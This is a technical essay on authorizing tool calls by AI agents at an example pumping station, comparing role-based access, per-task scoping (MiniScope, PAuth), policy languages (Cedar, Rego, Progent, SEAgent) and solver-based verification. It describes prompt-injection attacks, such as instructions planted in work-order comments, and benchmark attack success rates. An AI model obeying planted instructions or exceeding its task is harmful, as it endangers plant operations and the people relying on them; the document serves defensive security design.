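The simulated Modbus device in the tests had 100 writable registers, including a valve position, a heater's power and a conveyor's speed. A general write tool could set any of them to any of 65,536 values, which allows about 6.6 million different single-register writes. A role that sets one speed to a whole number from 40 to 60 needs only 21 of those writes.

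Xavier and colleagues tested three of their adapters in 870 runs with 2,820 tool calls. All 480 normal runs succeeded, including 30 in which the adapter correctly refused a write because writing was off. In another 210 runs with deliberate errors, the adapters always returned a well-formed error message. One stress test failed every time because the adapter for MQTT, a messaging protocol, didn't reconnect within a second of a restart. The tests used simulated devices on the same computer and fixed sequences of calls, with no language model choosing among the tools, so they show that the write switch works but not how an agent would behave with writing enabled. The team says the prototype has no role-based control, no authorization for individual users and no audit log, and recommends adding role-based control and audit logs before production use.

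A plant could use the switch to divide roles crudely by running two copies of the adapter, one read-only for the observer and maintenance agents and one with writing enabled for the operations agent. The tests used both configurations. The operations agent would still have the 6.6 million writes, though.

One fix is to replace the general tool with a narrow one, such as `set_pump_speed`. The register is set inside the tool, which also checks the range, so the agent cannot name another register. This is easy to review, but each new setting needs another tool. The alternative is to keep the general tool and attach limits to each tag, which is control engineers' term for a single data point. The tag for pump speed would accept values from 40 to 60, and tags without listed limits would accept no writes.

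Per-tag limits must apply to every way of writing to the register. IndustriConnect's Modbus adapter also offers bulk, typed and masked writes. A masked write changes selected bits and leaves the rest, so if the register holds 50, switching on a single bit can turn it into 114. The call's arguments contain the mask but not the resulting value, so the enforcement point must either calculate that value or refuse masked writes altogether. For a station with one pump, the narrow tool is the better choice.

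### Whose authority is the agent using?

The maintenance technician, who may not change the pump's speed, could ask the operations agent to set it to 55 percent. The agent's role allows the call, so if the tool server checks only that role, the technician can change the speed without permission. This is another instance of the confused deputy problem.

To fix this, an agent should take an action only if its role allows it, the person behind the request may do it, and the present task requires it. Where these sources limit a number, the agent may use only values within all of their ranges. If they set different rates, the lowest applies. The table shows the result for one invented request to each agent.

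| Agent | Role allows | Person may | Task requires | Effective access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Read flow, pressure, speed | Analyst: read flow and pressure | Chart tonight's flow | Read flow |
| Maintenance | Read all three; file work orders | Technician: read all three; file work orders for the pump | Report a worn bearing: read speed, file one order | Read speed; file one order for the pump |
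| Operations | Read all three; set speed 40–60, two calls a minute | Trainee operator: read all three; set speed 45–55 | Keep pressure up at the morning peak: read pressure, set speed 50–70 | Read pressure; set speed 50–55, two calls a minute |

The operations agent's lower limit comes from the task and its upper limit from the trainee, so a call for 58 percent fails even though the role would allow it. If the technician makes the request instead, no value is permitted.

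The task has to be a separate limit because an action can be within everyone's permissions even though nobody intended it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but renewing the subscription creates a contract, which is not part of processing invoices.

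Agent software often doesn't make this check. An audit reported in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the frameworks it covered let developers choose an agent's tools but did not authorize each call by default. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that if an agent doesn't pass on the person's identity, every call runs with the agent's own permissions. When the maintenance agent asks the operations agent for a change, that request also has to carry the technician's identity, or the intersection will use the wrong person's permissions.

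An agent that runs overnight may make a call that no person requested. The plant could treat the agent's standing instruction as the task and record the supervisor who approved it. Microsoft reports that teams often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two, and discover the problem during an incident, when they can't tell from the logs who authorized an action.

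### The roles that industrial standards already define

OPC UA has predefined roles, and some of their names match the station's agents. According to the OPC Foundation's *4.9 Roles*, an Observer may read live and historical data. An Operator may also write some live data and call some methods, which are functions the equipment offers. Engineer, Supervisor and two administrator roles cover configuration, supervision and security.

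The observer agent fits the Observer role well. The operations agent fits Operator less well, because "some live data" could include far more than one pump's speed. A plant can define its own role that may write only to a single node, but it can't put the 40 to 60 percent range in that role, because the permission is a set of yes-or-no flags for operations such as read and write. In the OPC Foundation's example, two operator roles may write to a node called SetPoint, and neither role limits the value. The tool server would have to enforce the range.

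The suggested permissions are also loose. OPC Labs' *OPC UA Well-Known Roles* notes that they leave terms such as "live data" undefined, and that one administrator role lacks permissions it would need for much of its work. Servers may implement none, part or all of the role mechanism, so a plant has to check each device.

OPC UA gives a session the permissions of all its roles, as the basic RBAC model does. If an agent's session has both its own narrow role and a person's broad one, it gets all the permissions of both roles, not just the ones they share. But the rules for granting a role can depend on both the user and the application. In the OPC Foundation's example, Joe gets an operator role when he connects from a particular operator station, but only basic browsing rights when he uses a generic program. A plant could use this to give "Joe through the AI assistant" a narrower role than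 Joe. The assistant would need its own certificate, and the rule would fail if the assistant could operate Joe's usual software, because the server would then receive that software's certificate.

IEC 62351-8, the international standard for role-based access control in power systems, explicitly allows software to hold roles. The second edition (IEC, 2026) assigns roles to "subjects", which may be people, automated systems or applications working without a user. Subjects include automated "computer agents", a term that covers ordinary control programs and isn't specific to language models. The standard requires support for a set of standard roles and defines a format for custom ones, which a utility can build from specific permissions or by adding constraints to existing permissions. It also covers operational states and areas of responsibility, so it already combines roles with some attributes.

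An AI agent can therefore have a role under either standard as written. Choosing the permissions is harder, and IEC 62351-8 does not cover how to design roles. A role written for a human operator may also permit too much, because its safety depends on the operator recognising when a permitted action would be foolish. For the operations agent, a custom role with one writable node would be safer than the standard Operator role.

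### Computing the smallest set of permissions

Some researchers want software to work out an agent's access for each task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for office services that use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account. OAuth groups operations into scopes, such as "read email", and one operation may belong to several scopes, as 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations do.

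MiniScope ranks one scope above another if it allows everything the other does and more. The agent submits a plan of its calls, and a solver chooses scopes so that at least one covers each call, at the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), where x(v) is 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 if it doesn't

MiniScope weights each scope by the number of operations it allows. It then prompts the user to approve any new scopes and checks each later call against the scopes the user granted.

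Zhu and colleagues tested the method on invented requests to ten real applications. For comparison, they asked language models to choose the scopes. Leading commercial models of 2025 matched the solver's choice in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and open models in 20 to 34 percent. The solver and the checks added 1 to 6 percent to an agent's running time. The researchers also applied the method to real products and found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, only read mail but requested permission to change and delete it.

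However, the number of operations in a scope is a questionable measure of its danger. For example, the station's tool server might have a `monitor` scope with six reading tools, including one for the pump's speed, and a `pump` scope with two tools that read and set that speed. An agent that only needs to read the speed could use either scope. MiniScope's default cost is six for `monitor` and two for `pump`, so the solver would choose `pump`, even though it lets the agent change the process. Zhu and colleagues allow for other cost models, and a plant could give every write a very high cost.

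This problem also occurs in published permission tables. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found that reading the details of a project in Google's BigQuery database service requires one of two scopes. One allows 286 operations, including writes, and the other, Google's read-only credential, allows 565. Neither scope includes all the operations of the other. About 30 percent of the tasks Xu generated from Microsoft's permission tables for its Graph service had no single smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2 percent of those based on Google's resource groupings. How often real agents meet such tasks is unknown. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. This seems right for a plant, where an engineer can judge whether one extra write permission matters more than a dozen extra read permissions.

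MiniScope also doesn't limit arguments within a scope. An agent that may set the pump's speed may set it to anything the tool accepts.

### Authorizing one task at a time

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, go further and derive permitted arguments from the task itself. They argue that a spending cap of $500 doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user said to pay $100. Likewise, an operator who asked for 50 percent may not accept 60, even though the permitted range is 40 to 60 percent. Their system, PAuth, would handle the task "if the pressure is below 3 bar, set the pump to 55 percent" as follows.

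1. The operator signs the text of the task, and each tool server involved receives a copy.
2. A language model on the server translates the text into a short program in a restricted language without loops. It sees only the task and the descriptions of the tools, so instructions hidden in a work order can't reach it.
3. Ordinary code works backwards from the call to `set_pump_speed` and keeps only the steps and conditions that the call depends on. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice. Here it requires a pressure reading below 3 bar and a speed of exactly 55.
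4. The server compiles the slice into rules.
5. When the agent reads the pressure, the server returns the value in a signed "envelope" that records which call produced it. When the agent tries to set the speed, the server checks the envelope and compares the call with the rules.

A call for 56 percent doesn't match, and neither does a call for 55 percent after a reading of 3.4 bar. In either case, PAuth prompts the user for approval.

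Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 office and shopping tasks. It let all 100 proceed without further approval when the wording gave every necessary detail, and 71 when the tasks kept their original, sometimes vague wording. It stopped all 634 calls that departed from the tasks and asked the user about them. These are strong results, although the researchers acknowledge that the tasks suited the method. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the concern that a task can be ambiguous, or that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and rely on the user to review each task before signing it.

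A more basic problem is that PAuth cannot authorize a value in advance if it depends on a language model's judgement. PAuth represents such a value with a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the server asks the user for approval every time. If the operations agent were told to choose a gentle speed because of the worn bearing, each change would need approval, which nobody at the control centre could give during a radio failure. PAuth can authorize the change in advance if a formula determines the speed, but then the task hardly needs a language model.

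### Are fixed roles too coarse for agents?

Fixed roles suit general-purpose agents poorly, as their critics argue. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, observes that an agent typically holds every tool its role might need, whatever it is doing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that such agents handle very different tasks across many systems and choose their tools as they go. A role that covers all of those tasks permits more than any one of them needs. Even the station's narrow role permits 720 speed changes in six hours, when the task may need only one.

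The station's agents are not general-purpose, though, and their permissions fit in a table of three rows, which a review board can approve once, before the agents start work. If software generated the permissions for each task, the board could review only the method that generates them. How easily a role can be audited depends on the product. Ferraiolo and colleagues left the ability to list a role's permissions out of their mandatory core because many accepted systems didn't offer it. Roles also tend to grow. Microsoft describes teams that start an agent with read access, find that it should also fix problems, and grant broader access than they intended.

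Fixed roles have a clearer advantage when the radio fails, because the station can store the table and apply it without contacting anyone. Under a system based only on tasks, the agent could carry out only instructions signed before the link failed. A supervisor could sign a general instruction to keep the town supplied, but one broad enough to cover six unpredictable hours would permit about as much as the role does.

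A plant can combine the two. Because effective access is an intersection, a task can only narrow what the role allows. Even if a language model misreads the task or is manipulated by an attacker, the speed can't leave the range of 40 to 60 percent. Noyan's proposal similarly sets the maximum access for each role, uses a classifier to narrow it for the task, and lists forbidden combinations. The narrowing works best if it happens before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets the limit for a whole task then, and lets helper agents receive only permissions within that limit.

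Narrowing permissions can wrongly block a useful call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that there is no agreed way to evaluate these methods, and recommends measuring false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. In the office tests, a false refusal meant the user had to give an extra approval, but at the station it could leave the town short of water if the radio is down and pressure is falling.

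## How is a permission written so that software can evaluate it?

An engineer can follow a permission such as "whole number, 40 to 60, at most two calls in any 60 seconds", but software needs it written in a language in which every line has exactly one meaning. Policy-as-code is the practice of writing access rules in such a language, keeping them under version control and having a separate program evaluate them. The older practice is to scatter the rules through the application's code. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) points out that an auditor then has to read that code to learn who may do what, and that a programmer can accidentally change the rules by dropping a single "not".

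### The pumping station's policy in Cedar

Their alternative is Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon Web Services uses in its own products. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a principal (whoever is asking) on a resource (the target), and it can add conditions on further facts, called the context. These ten lines cover the station's three roles. The plant's records list the station's only pump as pump 2.

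```
permit (principal in Role::"observer", action == Action::"read_measurement",
        resource in Group::"measurements");
permit (principal in Role::"maintenance", action == Action::"file_work_order",
        resource in Station::"station-1");
permit (principal in Role::"operations", action == Action::"set_pump_speed",
        resource == Device::"pump-2")
when { 40 <= context.speed && context.speed <= 60 &&
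       context.calls_last_60_s < 2 };
forbid (principal, action in Action::"write_equipment",
        resource in Zone::"safety");
```

The word `in` means membership of a group, directly or through other groups. The maintenance and operations roles belong to the observer role, so the first rule lets all three agents read measurements. The group `write_equipment` contains every tool that can change equipment. The policy covers only what each role allows, so limits that come from the person or the task would need further conditions.

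Suppose the operations agent asks to set pump 2 to 55 percent.

1. The enforcement point identifies the caller from the agent's credential, since the model could write any name into the call. It sends the decision point the agent's identity, the tool, the target and two context facts: a speed of 55, and no earlier calls in the last 60 seconds.
2. The decision point looks up the groups. The agent belongs to the operations role, and the pump belongs to the control zone.
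3. It compares the request with each rule. The first two rules concern other tools. The third applies, because the role, tool and target match and the conditions hold. The fourth doesn't apply, because the pump is outside the safety zone.
4. One permit applies and no prohibition does, so the answer is allow. The enforcement point runs the call and logs the time, the agent, the arguments, the facts it supplied, the decision, the rule behind it and the policy's version number.

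The same steps produce a refusal if the agent asks for 75 percent, or if it names the safety controller as its target.

| | 55 percent, pump 2 | 75 percent, pump 2 | 55 percent, safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third rule (permit) | Applies | Fails on speed | Fails on target |
| Fourth rule (forbid) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Reason in the log | Third rule | No permit applied | Fourth rule |

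Logging the reason as well as the decision helps staff tell which requests need urgent attention. A request for 75 percent may be an ordinary mistake, but staff should immediately check an agent that tries to write to the safety controller.

Cedar is stateless, as Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) note in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, so it keeps no record of earlier requests. The enforcement point must count recent calls and supply the count to the policy, and it must handle one call at a time. If two calls arrive together and each is evaluated with a count of one, both will pass, and the agent will have made three calls in a minute.

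### Default deny and overriding prohibitions

Cedar denies any request that no permit covers, so nobody had to write a rule against 75 percent. If engineers install a new valve, no agent can open it until someone writes a permit that covers it. This default builds Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of explicit permission into the language.

The program that evaluates the rules sets the default, so moving the rules to another program can change it. *Brain API* (2026) translated Cedar's published examples for the engine of its agent control system and compared the engine's decisions with those of Cedar's command-line tool. According to the paper, an engine that allows by default would admit every request the prohibitions failed to catch, "a silent and total inversion of intent". The system's engine denied by default and agreed with Cedar on 78 of 81 requests. The three disagreements were the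 safer kind of error, because the engine refused requests that Cedar allows.

The station's prohibition guards against overly broad permits added later. No permit currently lets an agent write to the safety controller, but a contractor commissioning a new pump might add a temporary permit for the operations agent to write to any device at the station, then forget to remove it. Cedar would still refuse the safety call, because one matching prohibition overrides any number of permits, whatever order the rules appear in. A reviewer can therefore check the safety rule by reading two lines, without searching the rest of the policy for exceptions. If the plant ever needs an exception, someone has to write it into the prohibition itself.

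*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. Ignoring a permit can only reduce access, but ignoring a prohibition can allow a call that should have been blocked. Suppose the safety rule depended on a context fact called `zone`, and a software update stopped the enforcement point from sending it. Cedar would ignore the prohibition, and the contractor's forgotten permit would let the call through.

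Cedar's validator can catch many such errors in advance by comparing the policy with a schema, which lists the entity types, their attributes and the facts that accompany each action. The station's rule avoids the problem by relying on group membership alone, but it still works only if someone has put the safety controller in the safety zone, which the validator doesn't check.

### How Rego differs

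Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose, open-source decision point whose policies are written in Rego. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* gives an example in which agents request changes to cloud infrastructure. The gateway sends Open Policy Agent the action, the agent's identity, details of the planned change and the time. The policy allows the change only if the agent may act in that environment, the plan's digital fingerprint is on a list, the plan's file name doesn't end in `-destroy.plan`, and the request falls within working hours.

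Cedar always denies by default and always lets a prohibition override a permission, but in Rego the author has to arrange both. The Rego policy denies by default because its author wrote `default allow = false`, and it blocks destructive plans because the author put that test inside the only `allow` rule. In Rego, a request passes if any `allow` rule succeeds, so a colleague who adds a second rule without the test could let a destructive plan through. An author can build an overriding prohibition in Rego, but has to design it and get everyone else to follow the design.

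Rego can express more than Cedar. It can search nested data, loop over lists and define helper functions. For example, it is simple to write a Rego rule that refuses a higher speed if the pressure rose in each of the last five readings. Cedar has no general loops, so the enforcement point would have to check the readings and supply the result as a fact.

Cedar's restrictions make its running time easier to predict. Most of its operations take constant time, its few looping operations take time proportional to the data, and evaluation always ends. In tests on three example applications, Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, found Cedar 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego. That difference hardly matters for an agent limited to two calls a minute. Rego's built-in function for fetching data over the network matters more at a remote station, because a careless author can write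 a rule that waits for a radio link that is down.

The restrictions also make Cedar easier to analyse. Software can translate a Cedar policy into a logical formula and answer questions about every possible request. This took 75.1 milliseconds on average in the same tests. Cedar seems the better choice for a policy as small as the station's. Rego makes more sense for a plant that already uses Open Policy Agent elsewhere or needs rules that do substantial calculation.

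### Progent: rules over tool names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed for language models, unlike Cedar and Rego. A Progent rule names one tool, allows or forbids it, sets conditions on the arguments and specifies what happens after a refusal. The pump's rule would allow `set_pump_speed` when the speed is from 40 to 60 inclusive. Progent checks prohibitions before permits and blocks any call that matches no rule, so its decisions follow the same pattern as Cedar's. The rules don't identify the caller, so each of the station's agents would need its own policy. A component outside the rules would also have to enforce the limit of two calls a minute.

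After a refusal, Progent can stop the agent, ask a person or return an error message. By default, it returns a message instructing the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. This suits office work, but an agent refused a speed of 75 percent will probably try 60, whether or not 60 is sensible. Asking a person won't help while the radio is down.

Progent changes the policy during the task. A language model drafts the first version from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new version. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, then checks whether the new version would allow any call that the old one didn't. If not, Progent applies the new version automatically; otherwise, the change needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

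Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, and on a second set, ASB. In a deliberately lax set-up where Progent approved every expansion automatically, attack success fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. They report that task completion was maintained on both. On AgentDojo, attack success was 2.5 percent when the first policy was never updated, and zero when a human reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was fairly small.

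Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that use only permitted calls. An intruder who persuades the operations agent to choose 60 percent instead of 50 is making this kind of attack.

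### Rules about where information came from

The policies described so far evaluate each tool call in isolation. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, also consider what led to the call. Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy binds every agent.

In SEAgent, someone first labels each tool by what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive it is, whether its output is private and whether that output can be trusted. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph showing which tools, agents and databases have passed information to which others. Each rule describes a path through this graph. For example, one rule denies any write or execute call of moderate or high sensitivity that follows from untrusted external information.

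SEAgent addresses a case that the Cedar policy misses. Suppose the operations agent may read comments on work orders, and an intruder has planted a request for 60 percent in one of them. The Cedar policy allows the call because 60 is within range. SEAgent would deny it because the path runs from an untrusted external source through the agent to a sensitive physical tool. It would also deny a sensible change prompted by a genuine comment about a worn bearing. Longer chains may need separate rules, because a wildcard in the algorithm that Ji and colleagues print appears to stand for a single step. A rule written for a path through one agent might therefore not match a path through two.

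Their other choices suit a pump less well. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule. Its conditions can test whether values are equal or match a text pattern, but not whether one is less than another, so an engineer would have to write the range 40 to 60 as a pattern of digits. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to. If a misread gauge led an agent to request 75 percent, the rules they tested would allow it. When rules conflict, SEAgent applies the most specific one. When a call needs a user's approval, the user can choose to allow that pattern permanently, and this exception is so specific that it takes priority in later decisions. In Cedar, no later permit can override a prohibition.

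| | Call that matches no rule | When rules conflict | Number ranges | Looks at the source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Denied | Prohibition wins | Yes | Only if supplied as a fact |
| Rego | Author decides | Author decides | Yes | Only if supplied as a fact |
| Progent | Denied | Prohibition wins | Yes | No |
| SEAgent | Allowed | Most specific rule wins | Only as text patterns | Yes |

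SEAgent stopped every attack in two sets of tests. Against an unprotected agent, 39.1 percent of attacks succeeded in AgentDojo, and 7.2 to 80.0 percent succeeded in an extended version of InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack. Ji and colleagues had no large test set for attacks in which one agent manipulates another, the main concern at the station, and relied on case studies.

Ji and colleagues measured task completion on API-Bank, a separate set of tasks without attacks, so it isn't clear how much useful work SEAgent prevented when it got its perfect score on AgentDojo. When each API-Bank task arrived as a single request, the share of correct tool calls rose from 70.3 to 74.7 percent for tasks with one tool and from 63.4 to 67.9 percent for those with three or more, but fell from 79.3 to 71.3 percent for those with two. SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks, both after the agent had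 read Wikipedia. In a second version, which used conversations and SEAgent's memory component, the average fell from 73.0 to 68.3 percent. Ji and colleagues call this difference modest, but the fall for two-tool tasks was large, from 74.4 to 50.0 percent.

Neither Progent nor SEAgent was tested with industrial equipment. For the station, it would make sense to start with Cedar's fixed limits and consider a rule about sources only if the operations agent has to read free text.

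### From a proposed change to a running policy

Engineers who later want to raise the pump's upper limit from 60 to 65 percent may need to change only one number in the policy. InfoQ considers it an advantage that a team can change its policy without reinstalling the gateway. In a plant, this also means that someone could change how hard an agent may drive a pump without touching the pump's controller. The plant therefore has to record changes to the policy file as changes to the control system, in line with the 2026 US guidance that policy changes should go through formal review.

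Version control shows reviewers the old and new lines side by side. Reviewers also need a list of the requests whose outcome would change, in this case requests for speeds from 61 to 65 percent. A process engineer has to judge whether the tank and pipes can take the higher speed, and a security engineer has to check that nothing else has changed.

The next step is to write automated tests, each pairing a request with the decision it should produce. Requests for speeds of 39 and 66 percent should be refused, and requests for 40 and 65 percent should be allowed. A third call within a minute should be refused, as should a request from the maintenance agent at any speed and every write to the safety controller. Some tests should leave out a fact, such as the call count, to confirm that the request is refused.

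The text of InfoQ's example gives the working hours as 09:00 to 17:00 UTC, but the code reads the hour in New York, so in winter the window runs from 14:00 to 22:00 UTC. Each version looks reasonable on its own, and Open Policy Agent would apply the wrong one without reporting an error. A single test for 10:00 UTC on a Tuesday would have exposed the mistake.

The new policy can then run beside the old one for a while. The enforcement point evaluates both, acts only on the old one, and logs every call on which they differ. If the differences are as expected, engineers can switch one station to the new policy before the rest.

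The control centre digitally signs the file before releasing it, and the station checks the signature before loading the file. A valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key approved exactly this text, but not whether 65 percent is safe.

Each release also needs a higher version number than the last, and the station should refuse a lower one. Otherwise an attacker who had kept an old, looser policy could reinstall it, and its signature would still be valid. To roll back, the control centre reissues the old rules under a new number. A return from 65 to 60 percent only narrows the agent's access, so the review board can approve it in advance and staff can use it at once. Undoing a change that had tightened the policy would widen access, so it deserves a fresh review. (Getting any new version to a station that has lost its radio link is a separate difficulty.)

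### Who writes the rules, and can a model draft them?

These mechanisms will enforce the range of 40 to 60 percent even if those numbers are wrong. For ordinary software, a developer writes the policy or derives it from the program's code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, and that often the only statement of intent is a user's request, which may leave a lot unsaid. For example, a user who asks an agent to comment on a bug report and then to summarise it has changed the access the agent needs without mentioning access.

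The station avoids much of this problem because its roles are fixed and narrow. Still, the process engineer knows the pump and why 60 percent is the limit, and the security engineer knows Cedar, but perhaps neither knows both. One appealing option is to have a language model translate between them.

Current models can write valid Cedar policies, but those policies often grant the wrong permissions. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models 375 sets of requirements in plain English and used a solver to check whether each resulting policy granted the required access without exceeding the limits. GPT-6 Astra produced valid Cedar 97.9 percent of the time, but 33.6 percent of its policies passed every check. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100 and 30.7 percent.

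In one of their examples, a company lets its finance managers make payments only during working hours and only on approved invoices, but waives the approval requirement for managers on the company's own network. The natural way to write this exception is as a second permit. But one permit is enough in Cedar, so managers on that network can now pay at midnight. Suppose the station's rule were "never when the tank is nearly full, and at most 60 percent unless a supervisor approves". The same mistake would let an approved call overfill the tank.

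Training helps, especially when the vocabulary stays the same. In the same study, a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 46.9 percent on the mixed requirements after training on about 5,400 checked examples. Another version, trained further on 1,024 cases from one invented organisation, solved 243 of 256 new cases. This is promising for plants because their lists of tools and equipment change slowly, but there seems to be no comparable test with a plant's rules.

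Another approach settles the meaning of the requirements before the model writes the policy. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) breaks the requirements into small statements, which a reviewer approves one at a time. Software combines the approved statements into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which it must not exceed. For the pump, the range of 40 to 60 percent would be both a floor and a ceiling, so the policy would have to allow every setting in that range and none outside it. The model then drafts a policy. After each failed check, it gets feedback on whether to tighten or loosen the draft, usually with an example of a request the draft handled wrongly. Each rule stays linked to the sentence it came from, which helps when a requirement changes years later.

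On 200 cases with known answers, this method produced a policy exactly equivalent to the correct one 89.0 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent when the same model wrote the policy directly. Direct drafting did much worse in the RAISE tests, but those used different models and requirements, so it's safer to compare results within each study than across them. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the method with human reviewers, which is presumably how a plant would want to use it.

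A drafted policy can also be too strict. Mondl and colleagues had a model turn 88 written rules for a medical-records agent into Cedar, added further restrictions from an existing tool server, and replayed recorded runs against the resulting policy. The policy blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary-task runs in which the agent tried to write something. Many of those refusals may be correct, since the written rules required a confirmation before every write. But the study measured how much of the rulebook the policy covered, not whether the agent could still do its job. A test that counted only blocked calls would give a high score to a pump policy that refused nearly every change. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protection that gets in the way too often.

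Models also misjudge how dangerous a tool is. When Ji and colleagues compared a model's labels for 80 tools with human ones, agreement was high overall but lowest for sensitivity. The model gave a low rating to a tool that opens web pages, while people rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site.

A model can reasonably draft the station's policy, then, provided that people supply the limits, approve each statement and write the tests. The approved statements need care because the draft is checked against them. AutoCedar completed 197 of its 200 cases, but 19 of the resulting policies were wrong. All 19 had passed every check because the approved target was wrong. In 16 of those cases, the only fault was that the target required access that the correct policy denied. If an engineer approves "up to 60 percent" and forgets the lower limit, the policy will still pass the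 solver's check, and the agent will be allowed to set the pump to zero.

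## What can be proved about a policy, and what can a proof not show?

A solver covers every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. But as AutoCedar's wrong policies show, its proof does not establish that the property being checked is the right one. The same is true of newer systems that prove properties of whole sequences of calls.

### One question about every request

A request at the pumping station comes down to a few facts: the caller's role, the tool, the target, the requested speed and the number of recent calls. Each rule in the station's policy is a condition on those facts. Call the three permits P₁, P₂ and P₃, and the prohibition F. The pump's permit and the safety prohibition become:

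P₃ = (role is operations) and (tool is `set_pump_speed`) and (target is pump 2) and (40 ≤ speed ≤ 60) and (recent calls < 2)

F = (tool is in `write_equipment`) and (target is in the safety zone)

Cedar allows a request only when a permit applies and no prohibition does, so the whole policy is one formula:

Allowed = (P₁ or P₂ or P₃) and not F

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any agent can write to the safety system. The solver looks for a role, a tool, a target and numbers such that the role is one of the three agent roles, the tool changes equipment, the target is in the safety zone and Allowed is true. The station's only tool that changes equipment is `set_pump_speed`, which belongs to `write_equipment`. Aiming it at the safety zone makes F true, but Allowed requires F to be false. The solver therefore finds no values that meet all the conditions, which proves that the policy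 refuses every such request.

Now suppose a contractor installs the general-purpose tool `write_register` and adds this rule:

```
permit (principal in Role::"operations", action == Action::"write_register",
        resource in Station::"station-1");
```

The contractor forgets to add the new tool to the group `write_equipment`. This time the solver finds a counterexample in which the operations role uses `write_register` on the safety controller. The new permit covers every device at the station, and the prohibition doesn't apply because the tool isn't in the group. The policy no longer blocks the command, though the one-way link still would.

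The solver finds this fault only if the engineer's question lists `write_register` among the tools that change equipment. If the question refers to the group `write_equipment` instead, the solver reports no problem, because the omission that broke the rule also hides the fault. It is safer to take the question's list of tools from the tool server.

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, an early tool of this kind for policies written in XACML, an older language. Margrave turns a policy into a decision diagram, a graph with a yes-or-no test at each branch point ("is the role student?") and paths that end in permit, deny or not applicable. It then checks whether the policy permits any request that would break a stated requirement. In a university example, a careless rule gave teaching assistants the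 same rights as faculty. Margrave returned one counterexample, a student who was also a teaching assistant and could assign final grades.

Some counterexamples describe situations that can't happen. An earlier counterexample in the same example was a single request to both receive and assign a grade, which XACML's definition of a request allows. Fisler and colleagues excluded it by adding a constraint that each request has only one action. The proof then depends on that constraint, so someone has to check that the real software never accepts a request with two actions.

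### What an edit changes

Change-impact analysis doesn't need a question. It compares the old and new policies on every request and lists the differences:

Newly allowed = Allowed(new) and not Allowed(old)

Newly denied = Allowed(old) and not Allowed(new)

When the pump's upper limit rises from 60 to 65 percent, reviewers need the first list, and the second is empty. For the contractor's edit, the first list would include writes to the safety controller, even though nobody had asked about safety.

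When Fisler and colleagues compared the university's policy before and after the careless rule, Margrave listed eight newly permitted combinations. Four involved final grades, which the edit should not have affected. They also tried Margrave on the policy of a working conference-management program, which had 50 yes-or-no variables. Loading the policy took about two seconds on a 1.5 GHz computer, and comparing two loaded versions took two milliseconds. That version of Margrave didn't handle complex conditions, so checking the pump's speed range would need a more recent solver. The later thesis *Margrave* presents a version that returns every scenario matching a query, including queries that compare two policies. The reviewer still has to notice which entries in the list are wrong.

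### Harm from a series of permitted calls

Sudden changes of speed can send pressure surges through a pipe. If the process engineer adds a rule that no call may change the speed by more than five percentage points, four permitted calls can still take the pump from 40 to 60 percent in just over a minute. An agent could also alternate between 50 and 55 percent for six hours. Each call would pass every rule, but the 720 changes would add up to 3,600 points of movement, equal to 180 trips across the pump's permitted range.

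A limit on total movement requires memory. Let M be the number of points the speed has moved during the current shift, and let the limit be 100. The enforcement point allows a change from speed s to speed s′ only if

M + |s′ − s| ≤ 100

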